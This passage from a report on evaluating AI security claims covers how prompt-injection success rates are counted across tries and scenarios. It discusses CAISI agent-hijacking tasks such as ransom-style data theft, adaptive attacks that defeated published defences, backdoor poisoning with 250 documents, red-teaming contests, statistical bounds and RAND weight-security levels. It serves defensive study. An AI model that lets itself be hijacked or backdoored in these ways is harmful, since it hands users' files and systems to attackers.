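More tries could not raise this above 50%. Applying the formula to the average gives the wrong answer because it treats every scenario as equally weak, when some don't have the weakness at all. Whenever the chance of success differs between scenarios but stays the same from try to try, the formula overestimates the chance of success within *k* attempts, by Jensen's inequality.

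Older results for one of Anthropic's models have this shape. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every try had the same chance of success, the formula would give 38% within ten tries, which is fairly close, but 99% within 100. By then, most of the attacks that were likely to work had probably already succeeded.

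Two systems can therefore have the same rate per attempt and very different rates within *k* attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found this in a single model when they varied its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The success rate on one try stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate within 49 tries rose with the temperature. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had practically no chance a small chance on each try, which adds up over 49 tries. If a vendor raised the temperature of its product, a test with one try per scenario might not detect the added risk.

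Learning can instead raise success within *k* tries above what the formula predicts from the first-try rate, because an attacker who sees why the first try failed may have a better chance on the second. The criminal group can learn this way on its own copy of the assistant, but hardly at all during the campaign.

### Five tasks with one average

A small experiment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how much an average over goals can hide. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo's simulated settings of an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The attacker had five tasks for the agent:

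- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious program
- send a stranger a login security code
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and send the user a ransom demand

On one try, the average success rate over the five tasks was 57%. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

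If every try had a 57% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries. Because the average after 25 tries was 80%, the success rate on at least one task was 80% or lower. If the chance of success on that task was the same on every try, it was at most about 6% per try. In a hypothetical example, four tasks at 71% and one that never worked would produce both of CAISI's averages. CAISI reports only that some tasks succeeded well over 57% of the time and others much less often, and that repetition changed the rates of individual tasks significantly.

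The average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. CAISI singles out the malicious program, which had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI still considers it serious enough to need defences.

The last task is the closest to what the criminal group wants, so the company can learn little about its own risk from the 57%. Even the success rate on that task might mislead because, as with the hotel booking in AgentDojo, an attack counted only if the agent completed every part. If the agent emailed the files but left out the ransom demand, the attack would count as a failure, even though the criminal group would have everything it wanted. A company should therefore ask for the success rate on each attacker goal, with the average as an extra.

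### Rates that developers publish

AI developers publish results like these in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, includes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection built with Gray Swan, AISI, CAISI and other developers. The benchmark follows a large public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. The last column below is calculated from the single-try rate, using the formula for equal, independent chances.

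| Model | One try | Within 15 tries | Within 15 if all chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5. Any rate from 0.15% to 0.25% rounds to 0.2%, and the formula turns that range into 2.2% to 3.7%. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to come from rounding, so its weakness was probably concentrated in some of the scenarios. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on the number of tries. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on one try and 10 times as vulnerable within 15 tries. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it tested the others through their public services, which may have had them.

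The same card reports two tests in which Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, had 200 tries at each scenario. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts) and no added safeguards:

| Test | Successful tries | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected if all chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

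Shade broke about a third of the coding scenarios but only one of the computer scenarios, even though its success rate per try was about the same in both tests. In the computer test, 0.54% of 2,800 tries is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. A company whose employees do something similar has much more reason to worry about that scenario than it would if it looked only at the 0.54% average.

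With only 14 scenarios, each one moves the result by seven percentage points. VentureBeat reports that in a similar setting, attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try. Within 200 tries, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Success in 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios would give those last two percentages, so the safeguards' apparent 21-point benefit may rest on three scenarios.

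Whether a defence appears to help can depend on which of the two ways of counting is used. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added probes, which check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding test, the share of successful tries fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Chance may explain both changes, but a vendor free to choose which number to report after the test could present the first as an improvement and leave out the second.

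OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives results from Gray Swan's attacks. They succeeded within 15 tries in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card reports 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's competition, while Anthropic used 1,130 from the first quarter of 2026. Astra's 8.5% therefore isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, even though both measure success within 15 tries on a benchmark of the same name.

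OpenAI tests indirect prompt injection with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. If the chance of success were the same in every case, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 3.1% of the time. If it varied between cases, that figure would be lower. Gray Swan's rate within 15 tries was higher, so its attacks were probably more effective per try than GPT-Red's, unless the two tests scored success differently. A rate per try from one test is therefore a poor basis for predicting success within 15 tries in another.

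The published rates for the GPT-5.6 models could easily mislead a buyer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rates per attempt in OpenAI's indirect tests, while Anthropic's card gives the rates within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark.

| Model | Per attempt, OpenAI's test | Within 15 tries, Gray Swan's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
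| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna looks the most secure in one column and the least secure in the other. The columns differ in both the attacks used and the number of tries, so the number of tries may not explain the reversal. Either way, a buyer who saw only one column wouldn't know about the other ranking.

The number of tries in a claim should depend on how many the attacker can make, since the 15 or 200 tries used in benchmarks are only conventions. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated tries make detection more likely. The software developer Simon Willison describes a public challenge to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. After about 6,000 attempts nobody had succeeded, and the assistant's Google account had been suspended because of the volume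 of incoming mail. So an attacker who needs thousands of emails may not get them delivered.

### Time and money to the first success

Counting tries makes less sense when the attacker can practise in private, as the criminal group can. The group's limit is then the two weeks and EUR 5,000 it can spend developing an email that works.

Littlewood and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). Reliability engineers describe a machine by how long it runs before it fails. For security, Littlewood and colleagues suggested replacing time with the effort an attacker spends before a breach, because a system that nobody attacks can go years without a breach without being secure. The safe ratings described earlier work the same way, with effort measured in minutes of tool time.

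Reporting the average effort can mislead. Suppose ten testers each work for up to 40 hours, and four succeed, after 10, 15, 20 and 25 hours. The average for those four is 17.5 hours, but it leaves out the six who didn't succeed within 40 hours. Nobody can calculate the average for all ten, since some might never have succeeded. Better figures to report are that four out of ten testers succeeded within 40 hours, or that it took 15 hours to reach a one-in-five chance of success. Both are points on the curve that links an attacker's budget to the probability of success.

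AISI has used expert hours to measure progress against misuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it compared how long its testers took to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests) for biological questions in two models released six months apart. The time rose from 10 minutes for the earlier model to more than 7 hours for the later one. A success rate would have missed this improvement, because the testers eventually got past both models' safeguards.

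The result depends on whose hours are counted. OpenAI reports that in an indirect prompt injection test against an older model, GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Hours worked by a specialist, an amateur and GPT-Red aren't equivalent, so they can't simply be added together.

Money makes different kinds of effort easier to compare. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's "cost to break" by the market price of a new flaw in it. A vendor can look for that price by raising a reward until someone collects it. The email assistant's vendor could offer EUR 5,000 for an email that gets a marked file out under the conditions in the claim. If someone collected the reward, the vendor would know that EUR 5,000 was enough to persuade at least one person to do the work.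 If nobody did, the attack might cost more, or few capable people might have heard of the offer. A criminal may also earn far more than EUR 5,000 from the file, and could then afford to spend more to get it.

### How much material the attacker must plant

A data poisoner may have no chance to try again, because training a large model can take months and the poisoner can't ask the company to repeat it. The poisoner's main difficulty is getting enough text into the training data, so a natural measure is the amount of text needed, either as a share of the data or as a number of documents.

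If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, developers of larger models would be safer, because the attacker would have to plant more text in their larger datasets. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular trigger phrase.

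The poisoning attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and roughly 0.0035% of the smallest's. A developer who saw only the percentages might conclude that the largest model was 20 times easier to poison, even though an attacker would have to write the same number of documents for either.

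The figure of 250 comes from tests on models that were small compared with leading commercial ones, and the behaviour tested, producing gibberish, is simple and fairly harmless. The researchers said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, so the result doesn't account for the work of getting them past a developer's filters. A claim based on this measure would have to state the behaviour, the model and how reliably the attack must work, just as a claim about cost has to state a chance of success.

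For the email assistant, the group's limit is a count of 20 emails per mailbox, and it would be a mistake to convert it to a share of the mailbox's traffic. One malicious email may be enough, so an employee who gets twice as much ordinary mail isn't necessarily twice as safe.

### The quantity for the email assistant

The next part of the assistant's claim, again invented, reads:

> The **quantity (p)** is the probability that a campaign of 20 emails to one mailbox achieves the outcome at least once. The testers report p separately for each kind of request the employee makes, and also report the share of individual emails that succeed.

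This quantity suits the group because the group wants one file and gains nothing if the assistant sends it again. The claim still includes the two weeks and EUR 5,000 as limits on how the group prepares its emails. The separate figures for each kind of request would show, for example, whether the assistant is safe when summarising mail but vulnerable when answering it.

The testers should run whole campaigns where they can. If they instead measure single emails and apply the formula, they assume that all 20 emails have the same chance of success and that the assistant treats each one independently. Under those assumptions, a 1% chance per campaign corresponds to about 0.05% per email, or one success in 2,000. But a real campaign might contain two strong emails and 18 weak ones, and an assistant that remembers earlier messages might become more suspicious after the first few.

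The figure also covers only one mailbox, and the company has 50. If the group sends the same 20 emails to all of them, with a 1% chance at each, its chance of getting the file from at least one mailbox depends on where the 1% comes from. If the assistant's answers vary at random and every mailbox is a fresh draw, the chance is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%

At the other extreme, one group in 100 might write a campaign that works on every copy of the assistant, while the other 99 groups' campaigns never work. The chance of any break-in at the company would then stay at 1%, but a successful group could get into all 50 mailboxes. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the testers can run each campaign many times and check whether the successes are spread across many campaigns or concentrated in a few.

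## Running a test that a real attacker would recognise

Before the testers can run campaigns against the email assistant, they need attack emails. The easiest source is a published collection of texts that have hijacked AI agents before. A program can try the whole collection overnight and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the product. But the criminal group can write something new, so a good result against the collection may be weak evidence of how well the assistant would resist the group.

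### What a list of old attacks misses

A static attack uses text that is fixed in advance, whatever the system does in response, while an adaptive attack is developed against the particular system and defence under test. Static attacks tend to make a product look more secure than it is, because the vendor can read the same collection of attacks as the testers and may have trained the model or adjusted a filter until those attacks stopped working. The attacks were also designed for older systems, which had other weaknesses.

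CAISI measured the difference with AISI, on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. The red team then wrote new attacks against the model, using a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, and tested them on held-back tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

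Holding tasks back lets a red team check whether an attack works on requests it wasn't developed on. An attack refined on one request might work only for that request, and the criminal group can't know what the employee will ask for. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an outsider may not need to know much about a company to hijack its agent. If CAISI had run the old attack thousands more times, it would have measured the 11% success rate very precisely but learned nothing about the 81% rate it found with new attacks.

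Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are the results for six of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
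|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | filters the input with a separate model | above 90% |
| PIGuard | filters the input with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

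With static attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues obtained the figures in the table with a search program. The program uses a language model to write new versions of the malicious text, tests them against the defended agent, uses another model to score how close each came to succeeding, and bases the next versions on the best ones. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving anything.

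They assumed that the attacker had a lot of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence works however much is used against it. A rate of 96% therefore disproves a claim that a defence stops all attacks, but it doesn't show what two people with EUR 5,000 could do. The program that attacked the filters also had access to their confidence scores, which an outsider might not have.

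The models in both studies are now old, and newer results are more mixed. In *PISmith* (2026), an attacker model trained by trial and error reached a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on a benchmark where every static attack failed. The static attacks had one try each, while the paper reports the trained attacker's results for both one try and up to ten, so extra tries may explain part of the gap.

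Larger recent models do much better. VentureBeat reports that Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% once Anthropic added safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

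A low rate against an adaptive attacker is better evidence than a low rate against an old list, but adaptive attackers differ greatly in strength. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a search similar to Nasr and colleagues' against a small model with the MetaSecAlign defence. It succeeded on 12.5% of tasks with up to 248 tries per task, compared with 96% for Nasr and colleagues. He and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite the attacks, while Nasr and colleagues used Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks also differed, and the defended models may have differed in size. The small defended model may also have been too weak to finish many of the attacker's tasks, since the same search succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks when the model had no defence. A vendor who reports an adaptive test should therefore say which model wrote the attacks, how many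 tries it had, and how often it beat the undefended product.

### Programs, hired experts and crowds

A search program can repeat the same procedure on every new version of a product, so it works well for comparing versions. It resembles an attacker who owns a copy of the target and uses software to practise attacks on it, as the criminal group could. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an internal program that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. Such a program is likely to find new combinations of known techniques, but may miss a technique it wasn't given.

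People have often done better than automated attacks. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones at finding the worst inputs. Nasr and colleagues' program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while people succeeded in all of them. However, the people were entrants in a competition with more than 500 participants, and a scenario counted if any of them succeeded, so the result compares one program with many people. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-Red found attacks in far more scenarios than human testers did. A company can't safely assume that either people or programs are stronger, and should use both if it can afford to.

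Hired experts are the closest match for a small group of attackers that wants one file. The company can choose how many testers to hire, how skilled they are and how long they work, and can withhold anything the real attackers wouldn't know. The main weakness is that two testers will try only the attacks they think of, so another pair might have succeeded where they failed.

An open competition collects many more ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts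 for every model, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successful attacks.

In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Seven scenarios required only the harmful action. The concealment requirement lowers the success rates. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, and roughly half of those also left no sign of it in the reply. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply that about 2% of attempts triggered the action, four times the headline rate. The criminal group's outcome counts whether or not the employee notices, so the rates for the harmful action alone are closer to what the company needs to know.

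The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could watch the agent respond before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A successful attack that was never submitted counted as a failure.

Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Because real attackers rarely know this much, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Calling them an upper bound is reasonable given how much participants knew, but participants could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked, while the criminal group can spend two weeks on one product.

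The contest therefore resembles a crowd of opportunists with a few specialists among them, and the specialists mattered most. One person contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company worried about one skilled pair of attackers should look at the best participants' results, since the average includes thousands of attempts by people who were still learning.

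After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from weak models could therefore give a strong model a perfect score without testing it seriously. If the company has to use a static list, it should choose attacks that have beaten the strongest models available. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues more generally that contests help because evaluations have to keep changing as attackers do.

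An earlier contest shows how far apart the average and the best attacks can be. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks made in one month by expert red-teamers, who tried to make agents built on 22 models break their deployment policies. Over 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.3%. The organisers used these data to build a benchmark whose attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. The 3.3% is the success rate of people still searching for an attack that works, while the benchmark's rate is closer to what an attacker would achieve by copying attacks that others have found. The criminal group may do this because its claim allows published attacks.

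### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

A vendor may report that its red team found thousands of successful attacks and that it has since trained the assistant to resist them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a better defence. They ran two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

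The researchers then trained copies of each model on each collection. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and imitation, in which the model learns to act as it would on clean content. They tested the trained models with three kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks succeeded.

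| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The program with more working attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only one of the gaps is large, and chance could easily explain differences of one or two tasks. On Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots.

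He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs get stuck on one technique, because they are rewarded for every success and gain little by trying another once one works. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing the same attack. To check this, the researchers had a language model break each attack down by technique, then measured how well each program's collection covered an unseen kind of attack. RL-Hammer's coverage soon levelled off, and PISmith's stagnated or fell.

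The researchers' own program earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique missing from its collection. Training on its attacks gave the lowest result in all four set-ups, between one and eight tasks out of 40. The program also collected more attacks than either rival, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the attacks' variety from that of their number. According to Help Net Security, the researchers haven't compared their measure of variety with human judgement.

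The same study has stronger evidence that the variety of attacks in a test matters. The researchers attacked Qwen3-4B with five kinds of static attack while PromptGuard filtered its input. Three kinds each succeeded at most 0.24% of the time, while the other two succeeded 20.00% and 31.19% of the time. The filter could look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on which kinds a tester picked.

Like PIGuard in the *AutoDojo* tests, PromptGuard can block the agent's legitimate work. Under the kind of attack that succeeded 0.24% of the time, the agent completed only 16.19% of user tasks, compared with 31.90% without the filter. When PromptGuard flags an email or document, it discards all of it, including whatever the agent needed for its job. With no attack present, the agent completed 63.92% of tasks, so a company that measured usefulness only on clean content would have missed the problem.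 The defence from He and colleagues let slightly more of these attacks through (1.43%), but the agent completed 58.10% of the tasks.

Reporting the number of techniques would be more informative than reporting the number of attacks, but researchers have no agreed way to count them. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated red-teaming system, treats the variety of techniques as a result in its own right and notes that the categories in existing lists overlap. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into 27 strategies, with some overlap, and the average attempt used about four of them. Until researchers settle on a list, testers can publish the one they used and show how many attacks of each type they tried and how many worked.

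### What a run without successes proves

Suppose the testers have a good mix of attacks and none of them works. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the number of trials determines how far above. If each trial succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, at least one success would have appeared more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

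n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in none of the 129 browser scenarios, so the bound is 3/129, or about 2.3%. If similar attackers could succeed in one in 50 browser scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still record no successes about 7% of the time. The bound also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of the sites and tasks users will bring to the browser.

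Repeated tries at the same scenario are good evidence about that scenario but add little about others, because they share a page and a task and so aren't independent. If the attackers had made ten tries in each of the 129 scenarios (ten is an invented figure), there would be 1,290 failures. The rule would then give 0.23%, but only by wrongly treating those tries as independent.

To show that the email assistant's rate is below 1% per campaign, the testers need

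0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

which first holds at n = 299. With 20 emails per campaign, that is 5,980 emails. The claim also requires a separate rate for each kind of request. If there are three kinds, showing that each is below 1% takes 897 campaigns.

A product that only just meets the 1% limit will probably fail this test. If the true success rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 campaigns without a success is only about 22%. At 0.1%, it is about 74%. The testers can allow for an occasional success by running more campaigns. For example, one success in 473 supports the same 1% limit with the same confidence.

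They have to choose between the two plans before they start. Suppose they plan 299 campaigns, see one success, and then extend the test to 473, hoping to see no more. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, up from 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

### Why an adaptive attacker voids the bound

The rule of three assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, an assumption that an adaptive attacker deliberately breaks. Suppose all 299 campaigns failed because a filter had learned to recognise some feature they shared. An attacker who works this out can write an email without that feature, and it might succeed half the time, which the 299 failures would not have ruled out. Similarly, a small sample doesn't explain the jump from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, since more trials of the old attacks would only have confirmed the 2%.

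For the bound to cover adaptation, each trial has to include it. One trial would then be the group's whole effort: two people who spend two weeks studying the assistant, changing their approach as they learn, and finally sending their 20 emails. At 160 hours per trial, 299 trials would take

299 × 160 = 47,840 hours

which is about 25 years of work for one person. Few companies would pay for that. If a company paid for six such trials and all of them failed, the exact formula gives

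1 − 0.05<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 39%

So up to 39% of pairs with the same skills and budget might still find a campaign that works. A vendor can fairly claim a rate below 1% for the campaigns the testers wrote, but for the attackers themselves it has to give the much weaker figure of 39% or argue from other evidence.

Search programs can carry out hundreds of adaptive efforts for the price of a few human ones. This helps if the program is at least as good as the group. But runs of the same program tend to miss the same attacks, so 299 failed runs are more like repeated attempts by one attacker than attempts by 299 different ones.

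### Rules, access and independence

Besides the number of campaigns, the testers should decide in advance which employee requests to hold back, what to do with runs in which the software crashes, and who settles disputes about whether an attack succeeded. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the automatic check sometimes gave the wrong verdict, and human judges ruled on the attacks that participants appealed. Participants have no reason to appeal when the check wrongly counts their attack as a success, so an appeals process will miss those mistakes unless someone also reviews the successes.

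The vendor must not change the product while the test runs. Rando and colleagues complain that providers often update their models without announcing it, which makes it unclear which version a result applies to. If the vendor fixes a weakness during the test, the testers should finish with the old version or start again with the new one.

In the runs that produce the reported rate, testers should have the same access as the attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defence, which is right for finding weaknesses. For the email assistant, the company can do both in sequence. The testers first work with only what the group could learn from published material and its own copy. They then receive the filter settings and logs, and report any further findings separately. If a little extra knowledge makes a big difference, as it did with MELON, the assistant's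 security depends on the vendor keeping that knowledge secret.

The people who choose the attacks shouldn't gain from the result, but this is hard to arrange. Developers test their own models, and outside testers have interests too. Gray Swan, which ran the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, sells red-teaming tools and protection for agents, so it benefits commercially when every model proves vulnerable. Several developers whose models were in the contest helped sponsor it, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. The organisers sensibly hid the models' names from participants and gave the full data to AISI and CAISI. For the email assistant, the company should hire the testers itself and not show the vendor the held-back requests.

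Testers also have to contain the agents they attack, because in 2026 models under test in some cyber evaluations reached real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, though, most of the environments in its evaluations have no internet connection.

### A common specification

Each vendor and testing firm currently decides most of these details for itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) proposes common specifications for "rigorous, adversary-calibrated red teaming", meaning tests whose strength matches a particular level of attacker. For the paper, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked possible projects for improving AI security. They placed the specifications second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security tools and guidance, but not among the ten most important projects.

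Some of the authors would profit from the idea. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments, and two of those are co-founders with shares in it. The authors disclose this and acknowledge that the recommendation could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the method. Even so, second place in this ranking is weak evidence that the specifications would be good value.

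Two research teams tested the same kind of defence with adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of 12.5% and 96%. A buyer who saw only one result couldn't have known how strong the attacker was. A specification could require every tester to state the attacker's people, hours, tools and number of tries in the same form.

The specification could also do harm if it prescribed the attacks. Vendors would train their products to resist those attacks, and the specification would become another static list. A safer specification would fix the attacker's resources and the way testers report results, and let the testers choose the attacks. People with no tests to sell should set the levels, since a testing firm gains from requirements that only it can meet.

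### The test for the email assistant

The next part of the assistant's claim, again invented, reads:

The **test (T)** has two stages. First, the company hires six pairs of testers, and each pair plays the group, with the group's knowledge, tools, time and money. Each pair practises on its own copy of the assistant and then hands over one finished campaign of 20 emails. Next, a program runs each campaign 50 times against the **version (V)** that the company uses, with employee requests that the testers haven't seen. The runs take place in an isolated copy of the mail system that delivers nothing to real addresses. The testers report the **date (D)**, the successes for each campaign and each kind of request, the techniques they tried, and the share of the employee's tasks that the assistant completed.

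The six campaigns give 300 runs, just over the 299 needed. If none succeeds, the testers can report a success rate below 1% for these campaigns, along with the 39% bound for pairs of attackers. If the runs cover three kinds of request equally, each kind has only 100 runs and a bound of about 3%.

Running each campaign 50 times also shows whether any successes are spread across the campaigns or come from just one. An overall rate of 6.7%, for example, could mean that five pairs had no successes and the sixth found an attack that worked in 20 of its 50 runs.

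## Measuring security when the full attack cannot be run

Attackers may also try to steal the weights of the model behind the email assistant. Anyone who had a copy could run the model without the vendor's filters and practise attacks on it in private. The provider may want to claim that it can resist such a theft, but no testing firm can stage 299 campaigns by a foreign intelligence service. Testers can imitate an insider more easily, but they can't measure how likely a real engineer is to take a bribe.

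Evaluators who cannot run the full attack instead check a list of controls, test individual steps of the theft, or calculate a physical limit that would apply to any thief.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defined a security level, from SL1 to SL5, for each of its five levels of attacker, and listed the controls it considers the minimum for that level. Each list includes all the controls from the levels below.

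| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts | multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | most opportunistic attacks by professionals | weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders | access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
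| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state groups | limits on output rate built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's security level (SL) definitions specify an attacker and an outcome, but no probability. They say that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but for SL5 they say only that someone could plausibly claim this.

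To choose the controls, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned the controls against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, eight methods were likely to be feasible only for attackers at the top two levels, so a company defending itself against criminals could leave out the controls against them. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, without a strict formula, to allow for overlapping controls and the need for a second layer if the first fails.

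The scores apply to attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, so they help show which attacks a level has to deal with, but not how much the listed controls reduce an attacker's chances. RAND didn't measure whether companies with every SL3 control keep out crime syndicates, and says its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

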